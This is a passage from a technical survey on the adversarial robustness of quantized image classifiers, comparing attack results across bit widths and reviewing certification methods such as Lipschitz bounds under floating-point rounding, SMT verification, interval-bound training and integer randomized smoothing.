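Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack as well as PGD to guard against masked gradients. They describe AutoAttack as a black-box attack, but only one of its four components, Square Attack, works without the network's gradients. Masked gradients can make the other three fail, as they can PGD. The robust accuracies in the table come from PGD alone.

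At a budget of 1/255, rounding did make the ordinarily trained networks more accurate under 20-step PGD. Rounding the activations to 2 bits raised accuracy by 33.5 points, while rounding only the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.3. Activation rounding can absorb very small shifts, but it also forces the attack to use approximate gradients, and either effect could produce this difference.

### Learning from a robust teacher

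Generating adversarial examples slows training, so Li and colleagues also tried distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The teacher was the robust full-precision ResNet-20, with 77.1% clean and 46.4% robust accuracy. The quantized student trained without generating any adversarial examples. Its clean and robust accuracies, in percent, are below.

| Starting weights | W3A3 | W4A4 | W6A6 | W8A8 | Full precision |
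|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.9 / 29.9 | 74.2 / 34.6 | 74.6 / 35.7 | 74.3 / 34.8 | 72.2 / 40.7 |
| Ordinary | 67.8 / 17.0 | 70.0 / 19.4 | 69.9 / 18.7 | 70.2 / 18.5 | 71.6 / 31.6 |
| Robust | failed | 74.4 / 45.1 | 76.4 / 48.5 | 76.7 / 48.2 | 76.7 / 47.9 |

When it started from the same kind of weights as the teacher, the student matched the teacher at 8 and 6 bits and fell slightly short at 4. With only 1% of the training set (500 images), the 6-bit student still scored 47.9% under attack, but the 4-bit student's clean accuracy dropped to 66.9%.

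Students with other starting weights lost 6 to 13 points of robust accuracy between full precision and 8 bits, but almost nothing more between 8 and 4 bits. Rounding error is very unlikely to be the cause, since it is tiny at 8 bits and much larger at 4. Some other difference between the quantized and full-precision runs must explain the drop, perhaps the learned clipping.

### How large a difference has to be

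A robust accuracy p measured on n test images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 47% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images has a standard error of 0.5 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacks only a fixed quarter of the test set to save computation, which doubles the standard error to 1 point. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points above the published ones for the same networks.

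Comparisons between bit widths are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because every network is tested on the same images and some of the error cancels. If rounding changes the outcome of the attack on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points. By that estimate, the 1.4-point rise that Li and colleagues found after 4-bit PTQ is probably not just due to the choice of test images. But it doesn't show that the rounded network is more robust, since PGD may work less well with approximate gradients.

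QAT adds another source of random variation, because each bit width needs its own training run. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95 ± 0.54% accuracy under AutoAttack for a PGD-trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 23.78 ± 0.08% on CIFAR-100. If 0.54 is the standard deviation between training runs, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 1.5 points about one time in 20. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1 point between bit widths would then take at least five runs at each width.

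Li and colleagues report one figure per setting. With adversarial QAT starting from robust weights, their quantized networks beat the full-precision one by 1.0, 1.2 and 2.1 points. All three comparisons use the same full-precision run, so an unusually low score on that run would produce all three gains. The safest reading is that quantizing to 4 to 8 bits made no clear difference.

### Multi-bit networks

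Frickenstein, Sampath and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multi-bit Convolutional Neural Networks*, report much larger gains from low precision. A multi-bit network approximates each weight matrix by a weighted sum of binary ones:

W ≈ α₁B₁ + α₂B₂ + … + α_M·B_M

Every entry of each B is +1 or −1, and training adjusts the factors α. With factors of 0.4 and 0.2, for example, the possible weights are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the same as on an evenly spaced 2-bit grid. The network represents activations the same way, with N binary terms. A "3×1" network has three terms for weights and one for activations, which allow up to eight weight levels and two activation levels.

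They compared these networks with ordinary fixed-point ones, which also used PACT, and with XNOR-Net, a standard binary network. The table gives accuracies in percent for ResNet-56 trained with FastAT, a form of adversarial training that uses a one-step attack. The test attack is 20-step PGD with a budget of 8.

| Network | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
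| Full precision | 84.0 | 38.5 | 56.2 | 23.6 |
| 4-bit | 85.6 | 40.5 | 58.3 | 22.1 |
| 2-bit | 81.8 | 46.0 | 54.9 | 22.5 |
| XNOR-Net | 75.6 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 27.3 |
| Multi-bit 3×1 | 77.0 | 52.0 | 47.2 | 25.9 |
| Multi-bit 3×3 | 81.7 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 26.7 |
| Multi-bit 5×5 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 26.6 |

In the main result, the 3×3 network beats the full-precision network by 13.6 points under attack on CIFAR-10. The gap is too large to be chance, but a poor baseline might explain part of it. The 4-bit network also beats the full-precision one on both clean and attacked images, and a pruned network beats it under attack, with 41.0% accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, lists 43.2% for the same kind of training on a much larger network, PreActResNet-18.

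On CIFAR-100, the 3×3 network leads by only 3 points, and the 2-bit fixed-point network, which gained 7.5 points on CIFAR-10, lost 1.1 points. Going from 3×3 to 5×5 raised clean accuracy but lowered PGD accuracy from 52.0% to 50.7% on CIFAR-10, although Frickenstein and colleagues write that adding binary terms increases both accuracy and robustness.

They attribute the robustness to the STE, which approximates gradients more crudely in a multi-bit network than in a fixed-point one, so that gradient-based attacks need larger perturbations. They also state that their networks don't obfuscate gradients, because the STE lets gradients through. These claims are hard to reconcile, since an attack that fails because its gradients are inaccurate is a case of gradient masking. They tested only with PGD, so nobody knows how much of the 13.6 points would remain under a transferred attack or with rescaled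 logits.

The PGD evaluation used carefully chosen settings, with three step sizes, up to 1,000 steps to check convergence, and five random starting points. However, it averaged the results from the five starts instead of keeping the worst one for each image.

Ordinarily trained networks were attacked using 20-step PGD with a budget of 2. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 scored 1.0% at full precision, 1.5% at 4 bits and 3.9% at 2 bits. ResNet-56 scored higher at full precision (4.8%) than at 4 or 2 bits (about 2.4% for both). XNOR-Net did best on ResNet-56, at 17.2%, but Gupta and Ajanthan reduced similar scores for binary networks to nearly zero by rescaling the logits.

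### Robust accuracy by bit width

The table shows results for adversarially trained networks. Each row gives the change in percentage points from a full-precision network in the same study. The attacks are all versions of PGD but vary in strength. QAT here means adversarial QAT.

| Bits | Study | Recipe and data set | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Thorsteinsson and colleagues | PTQ, CIFAR-10 | −0.1 | +0.9 |
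| 8 | Li and colleagues | PTQ, CIFAR-10 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| 8 | Li and colleagues | QAT from robust weights, CIFAR-10 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| 6 | Li and colleagues | PTQ, CIFAR-10 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| 6 | Li and colleagues | QAT from robust weights, CIFAR-10 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| 4 | Li and colleagues | PTQ, CIFAR-10 | −0.9 | +1.4 |
| 4 | Li and colleagues | QAT from robust weights, CIFAR-10 | −1.3 | +2.1 |
| 4 | Li and colleagues | QAT from random weights, CIFAR-10 | −4.1 | −1.0 |
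| 4 | Frickenstein and colleagues | QAT, CIFAR-10 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| 4 | Frickenstein and colleagues | QAT, CIFAR-100 | +2.2 | −1.5 |
| 3, weights only | Song and colleagues | PTQ with even levels, CIFAR-10 | −67.5 | −48.9 |
| About 3, weights only | Song, Ranjan and Li | PTQ chosen layer by layer, CIFAR-10 | −5.5 | +1.8 |
| 2, activations only | Lin and colleagues | QAT with ReLU6, CIFAR-10 | −4.5 | −1.6 |
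| 2 | Frickenstein and colleagues | QAT, CIFAR-10 | −2.2 | +7.5 |
| 2 | Frickenstein and colleagues | QAT, CIFAR-100 | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| 1 | Frickenstein and colleagues | QAT (XNOR-Net), CIFAR-10 | −8.4 | +5.7 |
| 1, weights only | Gupta and Ajanthan | QAT, CIFAR-10 | not compared | −5.0 to −7.8 |

There is no sign of a loss at 8 or 6 bits. Nearly all these tests simulate the rounding in software, but real hardware seems to behave the same way at 8 bits. In *AERIAL*, an 8-bit EEG classifier scored 27.6% under PGD in simulation and 27.8% on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer, and the two versions' predictions matched about 98% of the time.

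At 4 bits, robust accuracy rises or falls by about 2 points or less, which is close to the change that retraining alone can produce. Clean accuracy depends more on the recipe. Four bits is the lowest width at which different recipes and research groups get similar results.

Below 4 bits, the results don't agree. The three 2-bit rows show that 2-bit adversarial training can work, so the failures of Li and colleagues' W2A2 networks reflect ResNet-20 and its training more than 2-bit precision in general. ResNet-56 has about three times as many weights as ResNet-20, and ResNet-18 has about 40 times as many. The two large gains, at 2 bits and 1 bit, come from comparisons with the weak full-precision ResNet-56. The binary networks that Gupta and Ajanthan tested with a stronger attack were less robust than their full-precision network.

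### ImageNet

*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest ImageNet study, covering four architectures, three QAT methods and four bit widths. Xiao, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each quantized network from an ordinary full-precision one, without adversarial training, and attacked it with FGSM, PGD under three perturbation norms, and AutoAttack. Accuracy was almost zero at every bit width under the medium and large perturbation budgets, so they mainly report results for the smallest, 0.5/255, or half a brightness level.

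This table shows accuracy in percent for networks quantized with LSQ, a method that learns the step size. The last column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

| Network | Bits | Clean | FGSM | PGD | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32 | 71.1 | 26.4 | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 71.3 | 31.1 | 16.2 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 70.5 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 1.8 |
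| ResNet-18 | 2 | 66.0 | 46.9 | 33.0 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 32 | 76.6 | 45.6 | 25.3 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 77.5 | 49.0 | 28.0 | 3.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 77.0 | 55.2 | 37.8 | 7.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 11.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 32 | 72.6 | 24.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 | 72.4 | 35.9 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 70.3 | 53.4 | 38.8 | 5.4 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantization improves adversarial robustness and that fewer bits help more. Their 2-bit ResNet-18 scores 19 points above its full-precision version under PGD alone, but only 2.4 points above it under all the attacks together. Most of the 19-point advantage therefore came from images on which PGD failed but another attack succeeded. They also observe that LSQ does better than the other two methods under FGSM and PGD but worse under AutoAttack, as would be expected if the simpler attacks are less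 reliable on LSQ networks.

Some advantage still remains, the largest being for a 4-bit ResNet-50 quantized with PACT, which scored 13.7% under all attacks, compared with 3.0% at full precision. With 50,000 test images, sampling error is at most 0.2 points. Rounding may really remove some perturbations this small. But the combined score is an upper bound on robustness, not a lower bound as Xiao and colleagues call it, and their set of attacks includes no adversarial examples transferred from other networks.

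Fine-tuning may also account for part of the difference, since the quantized networks had extra training that the full-precision ones apparently did not get. The 8-bit ResNet-50 quantized with PACT scored 6.2% under all attacks, twice the full-precision figure, although 8-bit rounding changes a network very little. A full-precision network fine-tuned for the same length of time would have been a better baseline.

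Two-bit networks were again hard to train, and nine of the twelve failed, including every RegNetX-600M and MobileNetV2. Quantization also made networks more sensitive to noise, blur and weather effects. On images corrupted in these ways, ResNet-18's average accuracy was 32.8% at full precision. With DoReFa quantization, it was 30.9% at 4 bits and 23.3% at 2 bits.

The other ImageNet tests are consistent with a benefit limited to tiny perturbations. Guesmi and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained ResNet-34 networks at several bit widths. The 2-bit and 4-bit versions were more accurate than the full-precision one at small perturbation budgets, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the budget grew. At a budget of 2, Frickenstein and colleagues measured accuracies of 0.07% for a full-precision ResNet-18, 0.04% for a 2-bit one and at most 0.75% for multi-bit ones. Random guessing among 1,000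 classes gives 0.1%, so all of these networks have essentially failed and their ranking is of little use to a designer.

### Why the studies disagree

Li and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the recipe, and their results support this. At a budget of 8/255, ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy at any bit width, so researchers must use a weaker attack to see a difference. Studies of adversarially trained networks can use the full budget. The two kinds of study answer different questions, even when both report how robustness changes with bit width.

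The literature can be confusing enough to mislead specialists. Li and colleagues list *RobustMQ* among the studies in which robustness falls at lower bit widths, but Xiao and colleagues report in that paper that it rises.

The size of the perturbation matters even when the attack is the same. Under FGSM, Lin and colleagues found that activation rounding lowered accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8, while Xiao and colleagues found that quantization raised it at 0.5. In Lin and colleagues' measurements, rounding shrank small perturbations and enlarged larger ones, which could explain both results. The crossing curves that Guesmi and colleagues found on ImageNet follow the same pattern. The networks and data sets differ, though, so this explanation is only plausible.

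Whether the designer rounds weights or activations also matters. Li and colleagues' ordinary networks gained far more apparent robustness from 2-bit activations than from 2-bit weights. Frickenstein and colleagues found a similar difference in ordinarily trained ResNet-20s. PGD accuracy was 14.3% with one binary term for activations and three for weights, and 9.1% with three for activations and one for weights. After adversarial training, the corresponding ResNet-56 networks differed by only a percentage point on CIFAR-10. A study that rounds only weights will therefore tend to find less apparent robustness than one that rounds activations.

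### The distance from full precision

Low-bit studies mostly use small networks and simple training, and their scores are far below the best available. As of April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy. It is a 94-layer WideResNet trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. The quantized networks in the studies above mostly score between 45% and 52% under PGD, which is usually a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

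Network size explains much of the gap. The best PreActResNet-18 on RobustBench, also trained with synthetic images, reaches 58.5%, while the only ResNet-20 reaches 35.0%. Li and colleagues' full-precision ResNet-20 scored 46.4%, but not under AutoAttack, so the result may not be comparable. RobustBench marks two of its CIFAR-10 entries as compressed, with scores of 57.1% and 40.4%. Both are pruned, and no entry is listed as quantized.

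A fair test of a quantized entry would need more than standard AutoAttack. One listed network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps when the set of kept activations changes, much as rounding makes a quantized network's output jump. Its robust accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% after further restarts of two of the component attacks. Another entry, MeanSparse, removes small deviations of a feature from its average. Its robust accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.1% when the attack used a differentiable approximation in the backward pass.

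*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 38 robust full-precision networks on RobustBench for CIFAR-100, with an average robust accuracy of 32.1% at 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet, with an average of 46.7% at 4/255. Frickenstein and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks score 22% to 28%. Nobody seems to have published AutoAttack results for any of those 30 ImageNet networks at 8, 4 or 2 bits. The closest result is for ODG-Q's 4-bit ResNet-18, which kept 21.4% accuracy at a budget of 2 under a PGD attack whose steps were too large.

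Vision transformers are another gap, because the results below come from clean and unusual images, not adversarial ones. These models are harder to quantize than convolutional networks, at least when activations are rounded as well as weights. *Understanding vision transformer robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (2026) finds them fairly stable at 8 and 6 bits, but four small models lost between 12 and 17 points of clean accuracy when everything was rounded to 4 bits. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that rounding only the weights to 4 bits reduced accuracy by less than 1 point on ordinary ImageNet photographs, though one model lost over 4 points on sketches.

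Guesmi and colleagues attacked transformers quantized to 8 bits, but only with patches made on the full-precision versions. The success rate fell from about 94% to 65% on DeiT-B and from 92% to 62% on Swin-S. An attacker who optimized the patches on the quantized network would presumably do better. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list includes an adversarially trained transformer with 57.6% robust accuracy, so suitable full-precision models exist.

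Newer hardware also supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats (FP8 and FP4), but adversarial tests of image classifiers in these formats are hard to find. Results for evenly spaced levels may not apply to them. A common FP4 format has the positive levels 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the gap between levels is four times as large at the top of the range as near zero. A large activation could therefore shift further than a small one before its rounded value changed, but the change would also be larger.

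## Formal proofs of robustness for quantized arithmetic

An attack test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified, is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues stress that a certified prediction is stable but not necessarily correct.

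A robustness proof holds only for the arithmetic it assumes. Most verification tools assume real numbers with unlimited precision, but the network on a device rounds its results. The difference is rarely noticeable at 32 bits, but at 8 bits or fewer the rounded network is clearly a different function, and the proof may not hold for it.

### A Lipschitz certificate with numbers

The cheapest certificates use the network's Lipschitz constant. Let m be the margin, meaning the top logit minus a rival's logit, and let L bound how fast m can change as the image changes. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε can lower the margin by at most L · ε, so the rival cannot overtake if

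m > L · ε

The certified radius is m / L. For a network of linear layers and ReLUs, L is at most the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows in the output layer.

Suppose two hidden layers have spectral norms of 1.5 and 2, and the row difference has length 1.2. Then L is 3.6. If the top two logits are 6.3 and 4.5, the margin is 1.8 and the radius is 0.5. The certifier repeats the calculation for every other class and keeps the smallest radius, since a class with a lower logit may have a larger L.

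The certificate needs a true upper bound on L, which the Lipschitz penalty in Defensive Quantization doesn't provide. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so it can make the certified radius too large.

Mistakes in the software can also produce false certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely affects the true Lipschitz constants. A bug then made the certifier compute very small constants. The certifier reported the network as correct and robust on 98.42% of test images at a Euclidean budget of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the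 certified images. Their replacement uses exact fractions, and they checked its code with a program verifier.

### How rounding voids the certificate

Exact calculation in the certifier doesn't remove rounding errors in the network itself. Lipschitz bounds are usually pessimistic, but *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that their slack doesn't always absorb these errors. The paper's search started from test images, crossed a decision boundary, and then closed in on it from both sides. It found pairs of nearly identical images that the network classified differently, although the exact certifier had declared one image in each pair robust at the distance between them.

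These false certificates had radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in 32-bit floating point, far too small to matter in practice, and between 0.0004 and 0.009 in 16-bit. A separate search at the usual budgets found no false certificate for any test image on the three normally trained networks.

An adversary who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so the bias makes the layer round its outputs much like a coarse uniform quantizer, and the output layer's sums add further errors. The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and 9,549 of 10,000 test images were certified robust at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Murray found adversarial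 examples for 24 of them. Similarly altered networks had adversarial examples for 204 certified images on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images.

The corrected method leaves L alone and adds a separate allowance for rounding:

m̂ − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m̂ is the margin the network computes on the clean image. E₁ bounds the rounding error in that margin, and E₂ bounds the rounding error in the margin for any image within the budget. The proof needs both terms because it compares two runs of the network, and the result of each can differ from the result in real arithmetic. In the earlier example with ε = 0.3, L · ε is 1.08. The image still passes if E₁ and E₂ are 0.01 each, but fails if they are 0.4 each.

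Murray computes the error bounds layer by layer, with a recursion like the one in the theory section. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for the normally trained networks. In the last column, measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network tighten the error bounds.

| Data set | Euclidean budget | Clean accuracy | Real-arithmetic check | Corrected check | Corrected, with measurements |
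|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

The correction removes more than half of the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, even at 32 bits. Murray attributes this to the task rather than network size, because a network with the same hidden layers lost little on handwritten characters. Rounding error grows with the norm of the input vector, and the norm of a CIFAR-10 image is on average about 200 times the perturbation budget. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, that budget changes each by only about 0.65 of a brightness level.

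The corrected check certified nothing at 16 bits. It would probably do no better with an 8-bit integer network, although such networks usually add up their products exactly and round only once per layer. For a single layer of 512 activations with 8-bit levels between 0 and 6, the theory section's limit on the distance that rounding can add, s√n, is 0.0235 · √512 ≈ 0.53, which is nearly four times the CIFAR-10 budget.

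A designer could instead certify the full-precision network with extra margin and then quantize it. If quantization changes each logit by at most η for every image within the budget, the certificate still holds if m > L · ε + 2η. In the example above, η could be almost 0.36. Proving that η is small enough for all those images is difficult. Murray cites several methods that bound the difference between a network and its quantized version in this way, but notes that they assume real arithmetic for both.

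### Proofs for one bit width at a time

Every operation in an integer network is an exact calculation on a fixed number of bits, so the network's robustness can be expressed as a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether such conditions have a solution. The conditions require an image that is within the perturbation budget of the original and that the network, computed in its exact integer arithmetic, classifies differently. Any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists certifies that the network is robust around the original image within that budget.

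Giacobbe and colleagues found that robustness is not monotonic in the number of bits. A network can be robust at one bit width, vulnerable at a higher one, and robust again at one higher still. For example, suppose an attack can move an activation anywhere between 0.31 and 0.36, and the prediction changes if the rounded value exceeds 0.4. If activations are rounded to the nearest point on a uniform grid from 0 to 1, the attack fails at 2 bits, succeeds at 3 bits because 0.36 rounds up to 3/7 (about 0.43), and fails again at 4 bits because the whole range rounds to 1/3.

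| Bits | 0.31 rounds to | 0.36 rounds to | Prediction can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | No |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.429 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | No |
| No rounding | 0.31 | 0.36 | No |

At 3 bits, a rounding boundary falls between the two values, and the next level up is beyond the threshold. A certificate for the 4-bit network therefore doesn't apply to the 3-bit version, or vice versa. Average robust accuracy can still be similar across bit widths because changes on individual images can cancel out, so this finding is compatible with the nearly flat CIFAR-10 results between 4 and 8 bits.

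Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) prove in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying a quantized network exactly is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved using memory polynomial in the input size, with no limit on running time. The corresponding problem for real-valued ReLU networks is NP-complete, which researchers generally believe to be easier.

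The theorem applies less directly to ordinary classifiers than it seems to. It assumes that the bit width is part of the input and written in binary, so a short description can specify neurons with exponentially many bits. It also allows output conditions more complicated than "this logit is the largest". For a network fixed at 8 bits, one run is enough to check a proposed adversarial example, so deciding whether one exists is still in NP.

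A more practical obstacle is that verifiers for real-valued networks exploit ReLU's two straight pieces, while a quantized activation is a staircase with a flat piece for every level. Henzinger and colleagues therefore simplify the conditions before solving them, by computing the range of values each neuron can take and deleting the branches of its activation function that it can never reach. This deletion raised the number of MNIST cases the solver settled from 88 to 318.

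The test network used 6-bit arithmetic and had 52,650 parameters, about a fifth as many as ResNet-20. On MNIST, the improved method settled every case at a perturbation budget of 1 input level and 55.7% at a budget of 4, compared with 1.0% for the best earlier version. On Fashion-MNIST, it settled 40.9% at a budget of 4.

### Training with intervals

Attempts to prove robustness after training often fail because the network was not trained to be easy to verify. In *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022) make verification part of training. Their method, QA-IBP, passes a lower and an upper bound for each value through the network instead of a single number.

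Take a neuron with weights 2 and −3 and no bias, whose inputs lie in [4, 6] and [1, 3].

1. The midpoints are 5 and 2, and the half-widths are 1 and 1.
2. The output's midpoint is 2 · 5 − 3 · 2 = 4. Its half-width uses absolute weights: 2 · 1 + 3 · 1 = 5. The output therefore lies in [−1, 9].
3. The integer network rescales the result, here by 1/4, and rounds down. The bounds −0.25 and 2.25 become −1 and 2.
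4. Clipping to the permitted range of 0 to 15 gives [0, 2].

Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to a neuron's lower and upper bounds gives bounds that still enclose every value the neuron can produce. This holds even though a quantizer's jumps mean it has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, the network is provably robust on that image.

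The training loss penalizes overlap between these output bounds, and the STE supplies approximate gradients. The approximation can make training less effective, but it can't produce a false certificate, because the bounds are computed with the true rounding. Gradient masking therefore can't inflate certified accuracy, although it can inflate accuracy under attack.

Intervals are loose, however. If a neuron computes the difference between two copies of the same activation, the true result is always 0. But if the activation lies in [0, 4], the interval method returns [−4, 4], because it doesn't track that the copies are equal. These overestimates build up over layers, so training has to find weights that keep the intervals narrow.

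Lechner and colleagues also use the bounds in a complete verifier, which eventually either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example. When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier runs PGD to search for an adversarial example. If PGD finds none, the verifier splits the set of possible images in two and repeats the process on each half. The procedure always ends because there are finitely many integer images and the bounds are exact for a single image. But a budget of 4 allows up to nine values for each of 784 pixels, so they limited the verifier to 20 seconds per image.

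The table compares the certified accuracies, in percent, of 8-bit QA-IBP networks with those of the networks in the two earlier SMT studies. Budgets are in input levels.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 1 | MNIST, 4 | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, 1 | Fashion-MNIST, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1 | 92 | 0 | 85.6 | 44 | 0 |
| Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1 | 99 | 53 | 85.6 | 76 | 36 |
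| QA-IBP | 99.2 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 86.3 | 80.0 | 59.8 |

The large improvement at a budget of 4 comes mainly from training. Lechner and colleagues verified different, larger networks that they had trained to be certifiable. Henzinger and colleagues also tested only some of the images, which is why their certified accuracy of 99% exceeds the clean accuracy. The splitting step contributed little, reducing the share of undecided images on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 4 from 19.2% to 18.5%. The network's robust accuracy there lies between 59.8%, if it fails on all the undecided images, and 78.3%, if it is correct and robust on all of them.

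Verification is also much faster than before. Lechner and colleagues report that Giacobbe and colleagues' method took more than three hours on average for a smaller 8-bit network.

On CIFAR-10, QA-IBP did badly. The outcome depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

| Weight decay | Clean | Certified, 1 | Certified, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0 | 28.4 | 22.4 |
| 0.00005 | 39.6 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
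| 0.00001 | 83.1 | 0 | 0 |

Smaller weights keep the intervals narrow but leave the network less able to distinguish the classes. Lechner and colleagues interpret the table as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but their own diagnosis suggests that training broke down in the last row. The interval bounds, but not the ordinary activations, reached the ends of the quantizer's range, where the gradient is zero. Lechner and colleagues suggest adapting the range to the intervals during training. The zeros mean only that the method certified nothing, and the network's accuracy under attack may have been higher.

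### Smoothing with integers

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers at all. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a large majority can't disappear at once. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, the certified Euclidean radius is

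σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. The network can be anything, including a quantized one, because the votes already reflect its rounding.

Standard smoothing needs floating-point noise, which integer-only chips can't handle. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) replace this noise with samples from a discrete Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution over grid points. They store its precomputed inverse distribution function in a table, so both prediction and certification can use only integer arithmetic.

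Their printed proof seems to have a gap because it assumes the noise has the same distribution in every direction, which is true of a continuous Gaussian but not of one confined to a grid. The difference should be very small when the noise spans dozens of levels, as it does at σ = 0.25 with 8-bit pixels, but a strict guarantee would need to account for it.

Lin, Lou and colleagues tested an 8-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and an 8-bit ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Caltech-101. Certified accuracy was close to that of full-precision smoothing, though slightly lower in some cases. However, they excluded images on which the method abstained. Certified accuracy normally counts every test image, so any abstentions make their figures higher than they would be under the usual definition.

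The main benefit is speed. With 100,000 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 image, a desktop processor took 55.8 seconds per image for the integer version and 194.4 seconds for the full-precision one. Even the integer version is still far too slow for a camera or a drone. The guarantee is also statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance of certifying an image wrongly. But smoothing works with a network as large as ResNet-50, which is far larger than the networks Henzinger and colleagues verified exactly.

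### The gap between certified and measured robustness

On CIFAR-10, the best QA-IBP network had 22.4% certified accuracy at a budget of 4, while most adversarially trained low-bit networks scored 45% to 52% under PGD at a budget of 8. On MNIST, proofs succeed for most images, but the budget of 4 is only about a twentieth of the usual one.

Loose bounds and actual vulnerability both lower certified accuracy, and Murray's CIFAR-10 network gives some idea of how much each contributes. At the Euclidean budget of 0.141, the real-arithmetic check certified 46.1% of the predictions, whether correct or not. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not robust. The remaining 20.5% had neither a proof nor a known adversarial example. A tighter verifier or a stronger attack could settle those cases, but no verifier can certify the 33.4% unless the network is changed.
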